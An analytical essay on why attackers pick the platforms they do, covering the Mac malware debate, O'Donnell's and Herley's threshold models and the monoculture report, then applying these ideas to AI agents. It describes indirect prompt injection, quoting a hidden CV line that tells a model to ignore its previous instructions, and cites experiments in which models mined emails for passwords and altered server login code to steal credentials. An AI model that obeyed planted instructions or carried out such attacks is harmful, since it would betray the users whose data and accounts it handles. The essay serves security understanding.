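# Market share, target density and attackers' choice of platforms, from Mac malware to AI agents

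## The claim that attackers follow market share

Malware is software that works against the owner of the machine it runs on, for example by stealing passwords, showing unwanted advertisements, sending spam, or locking files until the owner pays. In the early 2000s nearly all of it ran on Microsoft Windows and almost none on Apple's Mac OS X. The usual explanation was that attackers target the system with the most users. Writing an attack takes work, and the same attack can hit every machine with the same software, so an attacker does best to write for the most widely used system and ignore the others, however weak their defences.

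The reasoning applies beyond desktop computers to any *platform*, meaning software that many targets share, such as an operating system, a system for running websites, or an AI product that acts for its users. An attacker can reuse one attack on all the targets that share a platform. A platform's *installed base* is the number of copies in use, and its *market share* is that number as a fraction of all comparable systems.

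### The argument over the Mac

Temin (2004) made the claim plainly in *Et tu, Mac?*. He had thrown out his Windows machines in 2002, bought an iMac, and felt smug about it until he heard of a Trojan horse (a malicious program that poses as a harmless one) for OS X. He now thought the Mac had stayed free of malware because it was "so small a target", with a single-digit share of desktop computers. Martin Reynolds, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Reuters in 2005 that every platform has vulnerabilities and that too few Macs were sold to interest attackers.

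Many Mac users thought Macs had fewer viruses because Apple had built the better system. The partisan Apple site MacDailyNews (2006) approvingly quoted David Pogue of the New York Times, who cited an Apple marketing email's claim that PCs had 114,000 viruses the previous year and Macs had none. Pogue argued that if market share were the reason, a platform with 5% of the market should have 5% of the viruses, or 5,700. Since Macs had none, he concluded that OS X must be "simply harder to hack".

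MIT Technology Review's October 2004 column *Hackers Target Apple?* discussed Opener, a program that switched off a Mac's firewall and collected its passwords. The column gave two reasons Macs had been safe. One was that Apple built OS X on Unix components, which the columnist considered more secure than Microsoft's software. The "more important" reason was that Macs made up only 4% of computers, and an attacker could write something that reached the other 96% in the same time. The column offers no evidence for ranking market share first.

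The 4-or-96 question does refute Pogue's arithmetic, though. If every attacker faces that choice, they all pick the 96, and the small platform gets almost none of the viruses rather than 4% of them. Gruber (2004), who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, had also made the proportionality argument, but he granted in a postscript that a platform with 90% of users might well draw more than 90% of attacks. He doubted that this could explain a near-total absence of attacks on Macs, since earlier Macs, with a share not much higher, had suffered serious viruses. He also pointed out that if hackers want fame, the first real OS X outbreak would bring far more of it than another Windows one. This counts against the argument in the Technology Review column, which assumed that hackers want "headlines and notoriety", but much less against a version of the claim in which they want money.

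Gruber's own guess was good engineering first, then users' habits, then luck. He thought OS X had fewer places for bad software to hide and Mac owners would not put up with it, whereas Windows owners had grown used to programs they never asked for. He also pointed out that nobody could refute the market-share claim unless the Mac reached a share like that of Windows. Comparing one big platform with one small one cannot separate the effect of size from that of engineering when the platforms differ in both. The explanations are also compatible. The security researcher Charlie Miller, quoted in SecurityWeek, called the Mac "safer, but less secure", comparing it to a farmhouse in the country with no locks.

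The claim at least yields a prediction, which Symantec made early. Naraine (2005), in *Mac OS X Will Become a Target, Symantec Warns*, reported the company's view that sales of the cheap Mac mini to less careful buyers would raise the risk. Symantec sold antivirus software, which is a reason to discount its view a little. In 2012, after the Flashback Trojan had infected hundreds of thousands of Macs, Nicolas Christin of Carnegie Mellon University said in Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* that low market share was the only reason criminals had not attacked Macs on a large scale before. Stefan Savage of the University of California, San Diego, was more careful in the same article. He agreed that share matters, but described a move to a new platform as an investment in skills and tools, and thought the established trade in Windows malware had "quite a bit of inertia".

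### Three thresholds

Most of these people assume there is some size at which the Mac stops being too small. They don't all mean the same size.

The *break-even threshold* is the installed base at which an attack's income covers its costs. If an attack costs $50,000 to build and earns an average of 50 cents for each copy of the platform in use, the threshold is 100,000 copies. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) gives the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building the attack. Small platforms tend to be less profitable to attack because this cost does not fall in proportion to the number of users. Attacking an application with 10,000 users costs less than attacking one with ten million, but more than a thousandth as much.

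The *switching threshold* is the market share at which a platform becomes more profitable to attack than the one attackers already target. A gang that can build only one attack this year, and would make a profit of $1 million on Windows or $200,000 on the Mac, stays with Windows even though attacking the Mac would also be profitable. *Musings* (;login:, 2012) recounts one such threshold, Adam O'Donnell's 2008 estimate that Macs would become attractive to attackers at about 16% of computers.

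The *spread threshold* is the share of compatible machines above which self-spreading code keeps spreading. For example, if each infected computer tries to infect ten others before its owner cleans it up, more than one in ten of those must run the right software, or the outbreak dies away. Ian Betteridge made this "epidemiological argument" about the Mac in 2008, and Gruber thought it partly true. The argument doesn't apply to malware that infects visitors to a web page, because that malware doesn't need one infected machine to find the next.

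In much of the old argument, people answered a claim about one threshold with evidence about another. Chicago Boyz's *The Myth of “Security Through Rarity”*, a blog post written when there were about 30 million Macs, asks how many tens or hundreds of millions there would have to be before an attack was worthwhile. That is a good question about break-even. But someone who believes in a switching threshold can accept that attacking Macs would have been profitable and still expect nobody to do it, because attacking Windows was more profitable.

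But that reply depends on attackers being scarce. A gang with more profitable ideas than programmers to carry them out will pursue only the best ones. If new criminals can enter the business freely, one of them will eventually take the Mac profits that established gangs pass up, so the relevant threshold is break-even. The Chicago Boyz post makes roughly this point when it compares Windows malware to a saturated market and the Mac to an underserved one. Savage's remarks about tools and inertia are the best answer to it in these exchanges. Newcomers to Mac malware could not enter freely, because they had few tools to buy and few people to learn from.

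### Market share is not target density

The same blog post says that one bright programmer could make a fortune by getting malware onto a few hundred thousand Macs, but this is not obvious. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, cites a wholesale market that paid about $100 to $180 per thousand infected machines in developed countries. At those prices, 300,000 Macs would fetch $30,000 to $54,000. A thief who emptied bank accounts could make more, but Herley argues that access to a machine is far from enough to get the money. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers when they find them. A thief with a stolen password therefore also needs a "mule" to receive the transfer and send the money on in a form the bank cannot recover, and mules are much harder to find than passwords.

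So the number that matters to a criminal is not the number of machines. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, calls a target *viable* if attacking it yields a net profit, and defines *target density*, written *d*, as viable targets divided by all targets. Suppose a criminal attacks everybody. Each viable target brings a net gain *G*, and each of the others wastes the cost of an attempt, *C*. The campaign makes money only if *dG* is greater than (1 − *d*)*C*, which rearranges to

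*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*).

When one target in a hundred is viable, an attacker profits only if a success brings in more than 99 times what a failed attempt costs. This condition doesn't depend on the size of the installed base. If viable targets are too sparse to meet it, a bigger platform means a bigger loss, at least for an attacker who can't tell good targets from bad in advance.

A platform with a smaller market share can be more profitable to attack if it has a higher density of viable targets. In a hypothetical example, one platform has 90 million users, of whom one in a thousand is viable, and another has 10 million, of whom one in fifty is. Each attempt costs $1 and each success brings in $200. Attacking every user would lose about $72 million on the large platform and earn about $30 million on the small one.

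The condition loosens as *C* approaches zero, and Herley gives spam as a case where it nearly does. A few viable victims are then enough to make up for any number of wasted attempts, and what counts is how many viable targets exist in total, set against the fixed cost of the attack. Market share doesn't reveal that number either. Some users have protection: if antivirus software stops four attacks in five on Windows, as O'Donnell assumed, a 90% share is worth about as much to an attacker as an 18% share without it. Others have nothing a thief can take away. Herley's example is a victim whose banking password the attacker records but whose money he cannot move irreversibly, which goes down as a failure and a cost. (He adds that being rich does not make someone viable, or else attacking the Forbes list would be a sure living.)

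Some users are also out of reach because they run different versions of the platform. Figures from Google for April 2004, which Gruber reproduced, put Windows at 92% of Google's users, with 49% on Windows XP, 21% on Windows 98, 18% on Windows 2000 and the rest on older versions. An attack that worked only on XP could reach about half the market. Estimates of the Mac's share also varied widely. Writers within a few years of each other put it at under 1.5% of desktop computers, 4% of Google's users, 5% of the market, and 10% or even 16% of all computer users, depending on what they counted and how much they favored Apple. These figures are too imprecise to support a threshold stated to the nearest percentage point.

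### Mass attackers and chosen victims

All of this describes a *mass attacker*, a criminal who uses one method against many targets and needs to profit on average. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) points out that knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the accounts are worth. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, which Herley presented in 2010, distinguishes mass attacks from targeted ones by their cost. A mass attack costs almost the same however many people it hits, so the attacker should "attack everyone as often as possible", as Herley told Threatpost for *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*. A targeted attack takes effort for every victim, so it makes sense only against people or organisations worth much more than average.

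The market-share claim applies only to mass attackers. Someone who wants one particular company's files has to attack whatever platform that company uses, however popular it is elsewhere. In an article that MacSurfer carried in 2012, O'Donnell conceded that his own model treated every computer as equally valuable, although a system that controls Iranian centrifuges is worth far more than "Grandma's PC". In the same year, attackers were using SabPub, a Mac Trojan built for spying, against individually selected people. SabPub shows that OS X was not impregnable, but neither it nor any other spying tool on a rare platform is a counterexample to the claim that mass attackers wait for market share.

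The distinction between the two kinds of attack may disappear. Carlini and colleagues argue that it depends on the price of human labour, and that language models (AI systems that read and write text) can do the per-victim work cheaply. They ran models over half a million emails from the energy company Enron and found more than 600 passwords, with over 95% of the hits correct. A conventional scanner found slightly more than 300, with just under 70% correct. The models cost roughly $60 to $100 for the whole collection, and the scanner cost $1.50. This was a laboratory demonstration that assumed the attacker had already stolen the emails. Still, if Carlini and colleagues are right, software that finds flaws cheaply and then works out what each victim would pay for would reduce the number of users an attacker needs to break even, by cutting costs and raising the income from each victim. Platforms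 with only thousands of users would then be worth attacking.

### Agents and indirect prompt injection

Language models are also becoming targets. An AI *agent* reads material and uses tools to act on a user's behalf. A language model processes the material and selects the next action, and ordinary software carries it out by sending an email, running a command or filling in a form. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists assistants that run code and connect to other services, agents that browse the web, and agents that work alongside programmers. An agent that sorts a user's inbox and answers routine messages needs access to the user's mail and permission to send.

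An agent also has to read what strangers write. *Indirect prompt injection* means planting instructions in material an agent will read, to make it act for the attacker. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This can work because the model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one run of text and predicts what should come next, without firmly distinguishing instructions from content. Developers can train models to resist such attacks, but David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the vulnerability. The harm depends on what the agent is allowed to do. A hidden line in an email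 can make an agent with full access to an inbox collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker, but an agent that can only read and summarise cannot send anything.

David C also expects popularity to bring trouble. SQL injection, an older attack that slips commands into a website's database, peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on such databases and few had defences. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their applications. His argument applies the market-share claim about Windows to agent products.

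The claim needs restating for agents, because the number of copies in use is an even poorer guide for a mass attacker than it was with the Mac. The planted text, or *payload*, does nothing until an agent reads it, and each reading is one *exposure*. Agents' *authority*, *A*, is the fraction of them with payments, credentials or data that the attacker could turn into money. A thief may gain nothing from a hundred million agents that only summarise web pages, but a great deal from a far smaller number with access to company accounts. Agents' *homogeneity*, *h*, is the fraction of all agents alike enough in model, tools and settings for one payload to be able to work on them. (A much-disputed 2003 report criticised Windows on similar grounds, as a *monoculture*, a population of systems so alike that one flaw affects most of them.) How widely used, how trusted with money and data, and how alike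 do agents have to be before prompt injection becomes a profitable industry?

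## Models of when a platform becomes worth attacking

### Where the 16% came from

In *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, Adam O'Donnell (2008) set out to predict if and when Mac malware would appear, using a few measurable quantities. The threshold at which the Mac becomes worth attacking follows from one line of algebra. Andy Greenberg gave the equations in the 2012 Forbes article that MacSurfer carried.

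Let *f* be the fraction of computers that are not Macs, and *v* the value to a criminal of taking over one machine. O'Donnell assumed that every PC ran antivirus software, that no Mac did, and that the software stopped 80% of new malware. Call that last figure *a*. Averaged over all the computers in the world, an attack on PCs then brings in (1 − *a*)*fv* per computer, and an attack on Macs brings in (1 − *f*)*v*. The two are equally good when

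(1 − *a*)*fv* = (1 − *f*)*v*.

The *v* cancels, which leaves *f* = 1/(2 − *a*). The Mac's share at that point is

1 − *f* = (1 − *a*)/(2 − *a*).

With *a* at 0.8 this is 0.2/1.2, or one sixth. For example, if 120 computers consist of 100 PCs and 20 unprotected Macs, the two platforms are worth the same to an attacker, because antivirus leaves only 20 of the PCs vulnerable.

Better antivirus on PCs therefore lowers the threshold for Macs:

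| Attacks stopped on PCs | Mac share at which attackers switch |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 33.3% |
| 80% | 16.7% |
| 90% | 9.1% |
| 93% | 6.5% |
| 99.7% | 0.3% |

If O'Donnell is right, people who install antivirus software on Windows make Mac users less safe, because they spoil the alternative.

Greenberg used this to explain why the Flashback Trojan appeared when the Mac had only about 11% of the market. O'Donnell told him that antivirus had become more effective than the 2008 article assumed. Greenberg put 93% into the equation, got a threshold of 6.5%, and concluded that Apple had passed it years before. But the 93% isn't comparable to O'Donnell's 80%, which was for new variants of malware. It was the worst score in an AV-Comparatives test of antivirus products on a set of 300,000 samples, and a product can recognise nearly everything in such a set and still miss newly written malware.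 The best product in the same test scored 99.7%. Using that figure in the equation would make the Mac the better target throughout the years when almost nobody attacked it.

A writer for SecurityBrief UK was unconvinced by game theory as "justification for an arbitrary figure". That criticism is a little unfair, since the algebra is sound, but the estimate that attackers switch at a market share of 16.7% rests on a guess that antivirus stops 80% of attacks, and a modest error in that guess produces a large error in the threshold. Computerwoche's *Mac malware goes from game to serious* also misreported the threshold for a 90% detection rate as about 6%, when the formula gives 9.1%.

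### Relaxing the assumptions

Because *v* drops out, the threshold for switching platforms is the same whether a compromised machine is worth ten cents or a thousand dollars. The equation can't show whether attacking either platform is profitable. O'Donnell admitted to Greenberg that he had simplified for clarity. The factors he left out are easy to add back one at a time, and they don't all move the threshold in the same direction.

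Suppose a Mac is worth *r* times as much to a criminal as a PC, and something on the Mac stops a fraction *b* of attacks. The threshold becomes

(1 − *a*)/[(1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*)*r*].

If a Mac is worth twice as much to an attacker as a PC, perhaps because Mac owners have more money to steal, the threshold falls from 16.7% to 9.1%. If it is worth half as much, the threshold rises to 28.6%. O'Donnell told Computerwoche that the assumption of equal value was less likely to hold for phones than for Macs. It is even less likely to hold for two AI agents when one can spend money and the other can only read.

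Protection on the Mac matters just as much. If Macs also stop 80% of attacks, the threshold goes back to 50%. *Malware and Market Share* (Arce, 2016) recounts an example from O'Donnell in which Windows has 85% of computers, the Mac has 4%, and Macs stop 80% of attacks. Windows would then have to stop more than 99% of attacks before attackers preferred the Mac. The assumption that Mac users had no antivirus was fairly safe, though. When Rik Farrow, the editor of ;login:, asked security experts in 2012, most did not run it on their own Macs. The assumption that every PC had antivirus is weaker. If one PC in ten has no antivirus, the threshold rises to about 22%.

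Switching costs also raise the threshold. Let *k* be the cost of moving to the Mac, as a fraction of what a criminal could earn by taking over every computer in the world. The threshold is then (1 − *a* + *k*)/(2 − *a*), so a *k* of 5% raises it from 16.7% to 20.8%. Attackers did face this cost, because there was little trade in Mac malware or the tools to write it. The researcher Tikkanen told Scientific American in 2012 that there was no real market in either, so attackers had to build their own. This slightly overstated the case, since Computerwoche had already described Weyland-Yutani Bot, a kit for building Mac Trojans that its developers were selling in 2011, and two of Farrow's contacts told him privately of an underground trade. Each kit that goes on sale reduces *k* for everyone who buys it.

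The biggest correction, for crowding, instead lowers the market share at which Macs become worth attacking. O'Donnell's equation in effect models a single attacker. Suppose that *n* gangs attack PCs and divide the income equally, while nobody attacks Macs. A gang that switches has all the Macs to itself, so switching pays once the Mac's share exceeds (1 − *a*)/(*n* + 1 − *a*). This threshold is O'Donnell's one sixth with one gang, but falls to 2% with ten. The Mac's share was already well above 2% when O'Donnell wrote.

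The gangs may have stayed on Windows because switching costs were high. Another possible reason is that they weren't competing for PCs. If a gang's income is limited by the supply of mules to move stolen money, there are more PCs than the gangs can use, and a gang gains little by having the Macs to itself because it would still need mules.

Testing the threshold also requires choosing a measure of market share. TUAW's *Malware, Macs, and crying wolf* compared Gartner's figure for the Mac, 9.7% of new computers sold at the end of 2010, with its share of web traffic in early 2011, which ranged from 11.7% to 17.6% in North America and parts of Europe. Securelist, the research site of the antivirus company Kaspersky, put Apple at just over 5% of the world's desktops and laptops in 2011. Depending on the measure, the Mac had either crossed O'Donnell's threshold that year or was less than a third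 of the way to it. The American figure would have mattered to a gang that sold stolen American card numbers.

### When most targets are worth nothing

O'Donnell's model assigns every machine the same value. In Cormac Herley's density model, most users are worth nothing to an attacker, who can't be sure which ones until after trying to attack them.

Herley supposes that the attacker gives each user a score based on whatever is visible, such as address, employer or type of account, and attacks everyone above some cut-off. Write *tp* (the true positive rate) for the fraction of viable users who get attacked, and *fp* (the false positive rate) for the fraction of non-viable users who do. With *N* users, and density *d*, gain *G* and cost *C* as before, the expected profit is

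*N*[*d* · *tp* · *G* − (1 − *d*) · *fp* · *C*].

Setting both rates to 1 gives the earlier condition for attacking everyone, *d* > *C*/(*G* + *C*). Below that density, the attacker has to select targets.

Lowering the cut-off raises both rates. A graph of *tp* against *fp* (engineers call it an ROC curve, from its origins in radar) climbs steeply at first, while the attacker is working through the best prospects, and then flattens as the remaining viable users become harder to tell from everyone else. Going a little further along the curve adds *dG* times the rise in *tp* and costs (1 − *d*)*C* times the rise in *fp*. The attacker should stop when these are equal, which is where the curve has a slope of

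((1 − *d*)/*d*) × (*C*/*G*).

The rarer the viable targets, the steeper the slope at which it makes sense to stop, and the fewer people the attacker goes after.

In Herley's worked example, a successful attack earns nine times what a failed one costs, and the attacker scores a randomly chosen viable user above a randomly chosen non-viable one 90% of the time. The formula gives a slope of 1 when one user in ten is viable and 11 when one in a hundred is. The table shows the results for a population of a million if each failure costs $1 and each success earns $9.

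| | 1 in 10 viable | 1 in 100 viable |
|---|---|---|
| Viable users | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Users attacked | 246,000 | 16,300 |
| Viable users attacked (victims) | 81,800 | 3,400 |
| Profit from choosing targets | $572,000 | $18,000 |
| Profit from attacking everyone | $0 | −$900,000 |

Density fell by a factor of 10, but the number of victims fell by a factor of 24 and the profit by a factor of 32. The attacker could rob any of the viable users in the second column, but two thirds of them escape because finding them would mean attacking too many people who yield nothing.

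Herley's abstract gives a larger figure, that a tenfold fall in density can cut the number of victims a thousandfold. An effect that large requires much rarer targets. With scores of the same quality and a success that gains 100 times what a failure costs, a fall in density from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million raises the slope at which the attacker should stop from about 1,000 to about 10,000. If scores follow bell curves, as Herley assumes, the attacker pursues about 0.18% of viable users at the first density and 0.0015% at the second. The share pursued falls by a factor of roughly 120 and there are ten times fewer viable users, so the number of victims falls by a factor of about 1,200.

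In a population of 200 million, though, this thousandfold drop is a fall from about four victims to none, so it happens where attackers already had almost nothing to gain. (Herley at one point gives 80 victims for the first case, but that number fits his better classifier, which ranks users correctly 95% of the time, and elsewhere he speaks of "a handful".) When target density falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 and one success covers the cost of 20 failures, Herley gives a 45-fold drop.

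Better information about targets lets an attacker reach far more of the viable users. At a slope of 1,000, an attacker whose scores rank users correctly 99% of the time reaches 32% of viable users, against 0.19% with scores that are right 90% of the time. But Herley points out that an attacker would normally learn to score people from past victims, perhaps hundreds of them, and there are few to learn from where viable users are rare. An attacker who guesses instead can earn far less than expected. In one of Herley's examples, an attacker thinks the scores are 99% accurate when they are 90% accurate, and overestimates density by a factor of ten and the gain from a success by a factor of five. The campaign earns about 1/6,900 of what the attacker expected.

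Herley argues that criminals can run out of money before a big prize makes up for their failures. If a success is worth 1,000 failures and each attempt costs $20, an attacker at the theoretically best stopping point still has a 37% chance of making 1,000 attempts without one victim, and would then be $20,000 down. Someone who starts with $10,000 has a 60% chance of losing it all before the first success, and so will attack only surer targets than the formula recommends. This limits small operators more than large ones, and limits a gang even less if it can rent out its attack and let others carry the risk.

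Herley's "Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?" argues that an implausible story helps scammers select targets. Of the scam emails in one online catalogue, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34% named some other West African country, although many people have heard of the "Nigerian scam". Sending the email costs almost nothing, but the scammer has to spend days corresponding with anyone who answers. A more believable story would bring in more replies, mostly from people who would back out before paying. The absurd story puts those people off at the start, so the people who still answer are more likely to pay. Herley infers this from the wording of the emails and has no accounts from scammers to show that they planned it.

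Herley also concludes that attacks reach fewer users when weaknesses vary. Suppose an attack on one shared weakness reaches 34% of viable users. If half of those users have one weakness and half have another, and the attacker runs a separate campaign for each, the figure falls to 21.3%. With twenty weaknesses, it falls to 1.96%. He even describes a population in which everyone is vulnerable to one of 10,000 attacks but fewer than 1% become victims.

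The protection that variety gives depends on attackers not knowing who has which weakness. Each campaign then has to search the whole population for a smaller number of people it would work on. But a website can usually see whether a visitor is on Windows or a Mac, and can serve each the right attack. When attackers can sort people like that, the density of viable targets within each group is as high as it would be if the whole population shared one weakness, and the only extra work for attackers is building more attacks.

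### Access is not money

The gain *G* in these models is the money the attacker keeps, which is much harder to get than access. Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* gives the example of the journalist Matt Honan, whose attackers spent several hours getting into his Twitter and iTunes accounts and then wiped his devices. Honan thought he was lucky because they could have used his email to reach his bank account. Herley thinks he was almost certainly wrong, because the attackers would still have needed money mules, and each mule can be used only once or twice before the bank starts reversing the transfers.

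The revenues Herley cites are small for crimes on such a scale. A botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners $2.7 million. Fake antivirus programs, which frighten people into paying to remove infections they don't have, took in about $97 million worldwide. These figures are now old, and Herley mentions ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, as one option among several. By 2025 Carlini and colleagues were calling it one of the most popular ways to make money from a hijacked machine, and they credit Bitcoin with making illicit transfers easier. When victims pay criminals directly in a currency whose transfers no bank can reverse, the criminals don't need a mule. So *G* can change a lot while the machines, their owners and their defences stay the same.

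Herley's later paper also gives an example of how evidence that a user is viable becomes less conclusive as viable users become rarer. Suppose certain signs give a 90% chance that a user is viable when 1 user in 100 is. Herley states that when 1 in 100,000 is viable, the same signs give a chance of only 0.09%. He gets this figure by treating the chance as proportional to the density of viable users. That approximation works only when the chance is small, so it doesn't apply to a starting chance of 90%.

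The exact calculation is easiest with odds. If 1 in 100 users is viable, the starting odds are 1 to 99. The signs raise these to 9 to 1, so the signs must be 9 × 99 = 891 times as common among viable users as among the rest. If only 1 in 100,000 is viable, the starting odds are 1 to 99,999, and multiplying by 891 gives about 0.0089 to 1, or a chance of roughly 0.9%. That is one success in about 113 attempts, compared with Herley's one in 1,100. If a success gains 200 times what a failure costs, the attack would be profitable at the correct rate, although Herley's figure implies a heavy loss.

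Herley's general point still holds, because something nearly certain has still become unlikely. Signs 891 times as common among viable users as among other users would be extraordinary. Herley compares this with mammography, where, after decades of work and millions of cases, a positive result is about 14.5 times as common in women with cancer as in women without it.

### Development costs and rarely used software

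Neither O'Donnell nor Herley counts the cost of building the attack. Without that cost, there is no break-even platform size, because an attack that makes a profit on each user is profitable on a platform of any size. Carlini and colleagues subtract the cost in their equation for the value of an attack and treat it as largely fixed, since someone has to take the program apart and understand it whether it has a thousand users or a million. Popular programs cost more to attack because others have already found the easy flaws.

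This fits Herley's model. In his example, the average user was worth 57 cents to the attacker when 1 in 10 users was viable and 1.8 cents when 1 in 100 was. If the attack costs $50,000 to develop, it breaks even at 87,000 users in the first case and 2.8 million in the second. An attack can therefore break even on one platform and lose money on another with the same market share.

Language models could lower the threshold by reducing either cost. If the development cost fell to $5,000, the threshold would fall from 2.8 million users to 280,000. If instead the cost of a failed attempt fell from $1 to 10 cents, with gains unchanged, the attacker could afford to try many more people. The average user would then be worth about 5.6 cents, and the threshold would fall to about 900,000.

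Carlini and colleagues tested how cheaply a model could find flaws in obscure software. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the source code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model flagged 54 as vulnerable. The researchers checked each report by hand and confirmed 19, three of them serious. One extension fetched its settings from a web address that the developer had let lapse, so anyone who registered it could have inserted code into pages the extension's users visited, including a bank's. Only one developer replied when the researchers wrote to them.

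The whole run cost $270, or $90 for each serious flaw. That is cheap compared with human experts, but an attacker targeting three extensions with under 1,000 users each would need to make at least 9 cents per user just to cover the cost of the search. The model also could not yet write a working attack. Carlini and colleagues concluded that such an attack probably wasn't profitable at the time. Companies with millions of users were paying an average reward of only $501 for reports of the same type of flaw.

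The second half of their argument is that language models could increase an attacker's income. Mass attackers have so far had to do the same thing to every victim, and ransomware suits this because nearly everyone wants their files back. A model could read what is on each machine and work out what its owner would pay for. In one test, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each Enron employee's emails and asked it to describe the people the employee wrote to. Without any hint, it found a trader who was having an affair with a colleague. No other model they tried could do this reliably, and running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over all the emails would have cost several thousand dollars.

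Searching for something rare costs even more per find. The team had another model search a million images from the web for private financial documents. It flagged 210, of which 12 were real. At about a cent an image, the search comes to about $10,000, or more than $800 per real document. Herley's density problem therefore applies to automated searches too.

AI models also let one attack work on different systems. The researchers set up five web servers with different software, written in four programming languages, and gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet control of each with the same instructions: find the code that handles logins, change it to send passwords to the attacker, and restart the server. It altered the code correctly on all five and restarted four. Without a model, an attacker would have had to write a separate program for each server. That extra work had been the only obstacle variety created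 for an attacker who can sort targets by software, and here the model did it.

In another test, a model used a bank's website from inside a customer's session to try to send $500 to a given address. It completed the 11 clicks and 7 form entries for about $3. But the bank asks customers to confirm any payment to a new recipient through a second channel, which would have stopped a thief.

Carlini and colleagues argue that a model's mistakes matter little to criminals, since an attacker whose attempts fail one time in ten loses only a tenth of the income. That is true when failures cost almost nothing, but with the browser extensions, 35 of the 54 reports were wrong and somebody had to check them all. The researchers expected models to take over the checking and prices to keep falling. GPT-4o mini was already finding passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4 had at launch, at a hundredth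 of the price. Their tests used models from early 2025, so the dollar figures have dated quickly, and the experiments are better evidence that each step is possible than of what it costs now.

Herley's attacker can learn to recognise rare victims only after robbing many of them. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about people and money, so it might be able to rank targets fairly well from the start. None of these experiments measured whether it can. If it can, low target density protects people less than Herley supposed.

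### When users move too

All these models take the number of users as given. In Arce's model, users can leave a platform because criminals attack it. Platform 1 has market share *s* and stops a fraction *p* of attacks, and platform 2 has the remaining share and stops a fraction *q*. Users benefit from a platform that others use, but lose that benefit if an attack gets through. Attackers prefer a platform with many users and weak defences. Arce looks for an equilibrium, where neither users nor attackers would gain by switching platforms.

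An attacker's return from platform 1 is (1 − *p*)*s*, and Arce multiplies it by the chance that a given user has chosen that platform, which in balance is also *s*. Doing the same for platform 2 and setting the two equal gives (1 − *p*)*s*² = (1 − *q*)(1 − *s*)², and so

*s*/(1 − *s*) = √[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)].

The ratio of the platforms' market shares is the square root of the inverse ratio of their vulnerabilities. If platform 1 stops 50% of attacks and platform 2 stops 30%, platform 1 ends up with 54% of users and, from the other half of Arce's solution, 79% of the malware. If platform 1 then improves to stop 55% of attacks, its market share rises slightly to 55.5% and its share of the malware rises to 90%, because better security attracts users, who in turn attract attackers.

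O'Donnell's equation gives the opposite result, that better defences on the large platform send attackers to the small one. The two results can both be right over different periods, because criminals can change targets in months, while a company that uses Windows throughout takes years to leave. O'Donnell's result is the better guide until users switch platforms.

Arce's formula fits the PC market poorly. The paper puts Windows at 91% of PCs and the Mac at 7.5%, a ratio of about 12. For the square-root rule to produce that ratio, the share of attacks that succeed would have to be about 147 times as large on the Mac as on Windows. The model doesn't allow such a large difference. The conditions Arce assumes, under which both platforms keep some users and some attackers, hold only if the vulnerability ratio is below 2 − *q*. The vulnerability ratio is therefore always below 2, which limits any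 platform to about 59% of the market. Windows reached 91% because of factors the model leaves out, such as the software people needed and the machines their employers bought.

The square root appears only because the market share enters the attacker's return twice. If it enters once, the condition becomes (1 − *p*)*s* = (1 − *q*)(1 − *s*), which is O'Donnell's equation with some protection on both platforms. O'Donnell treats this condition as a threshold that the Mac might one day cross, while Arce treats it as the market's equilibrium.

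*Malware and market share*, a published comment, criticizes the users' side of the model. It objects that Arce makes each user's benefit grow with the square of the number of users, whereas under Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb about the value of networks, it grows in proportion to that number. In the 2016 version the benefit is *s*/(1 − *s*), which also grows faster than proportionally. Correcting this would change how the malware divides between the platforms but not the square-root rule, which comes from the attackers' side alone.

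An earlier model handles lopsided markets better because its customers have reasons besides security to choose a product. In Galbreth and Shor's *The Impact of Malicious Agents on the Enterprise Software Industry*, each business customer weighs a product's quality, fit and price against the expected loss from attacks. The chance of an attack rises with the number of customers, so each new buyer makes the product slightly riskier for the others. If a successful attack would cost a firm $1 million, and the yearly chance of one is 3% with the popular product and 0.5% with an obscure one, the firm should be willing to accept up to $25,000 a year of inconvenience to use the obscure one.

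At least one firm reasoned this way. Its chief technology officer told one of the two researchers that the leading product had better support and staff who were easier to find, but also "an army of hackers and script-kiddies", so the firm had moved to a much less popular rival. In Galbreth and Shor's model, an inferior product can survive by serving a market too small to be worth attacking, and its maker is better off than it would be if there were no attackers. Its customers are safe only while there are few of them. Firefox won users from Internet Explorer partly because people thought it was safer, and attacks on it increased as its share of the browser market grew from 3.5% in 2004 to about 23% in 2009.

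## The argument over software monoculture

### The 2003 report

In September 2003 seven security specialists argued in *CyberInsecurity* that the world's dependence on Windows was itself a danger (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). They wrote the paper for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had long opposed Microsoft in antitrust cases. The association said that it and the specialists had reached their conclusions independently. Dan Geer, the lead author, lost his job at @Stake, a security firm that did business with Microsoft. Both companies denied that Microsoft was involved, according to eWeek's *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture*.

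Geer and colleagues thought only two kinds of attack could threaten a whole society. An attacker could hit something unique and indispensable, such as the computers that direct air traffic, or could start a *cascade failure*, in which each compromised machine attacks others. A country knows where its unique machines are and can pay experts to guard them, but it can't do that for millions of home and office PCs whose owners know little about security. The worms Nimda and Slammer, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, had spread quickly through Windows machines because nearly all of those machines had the same flaws.

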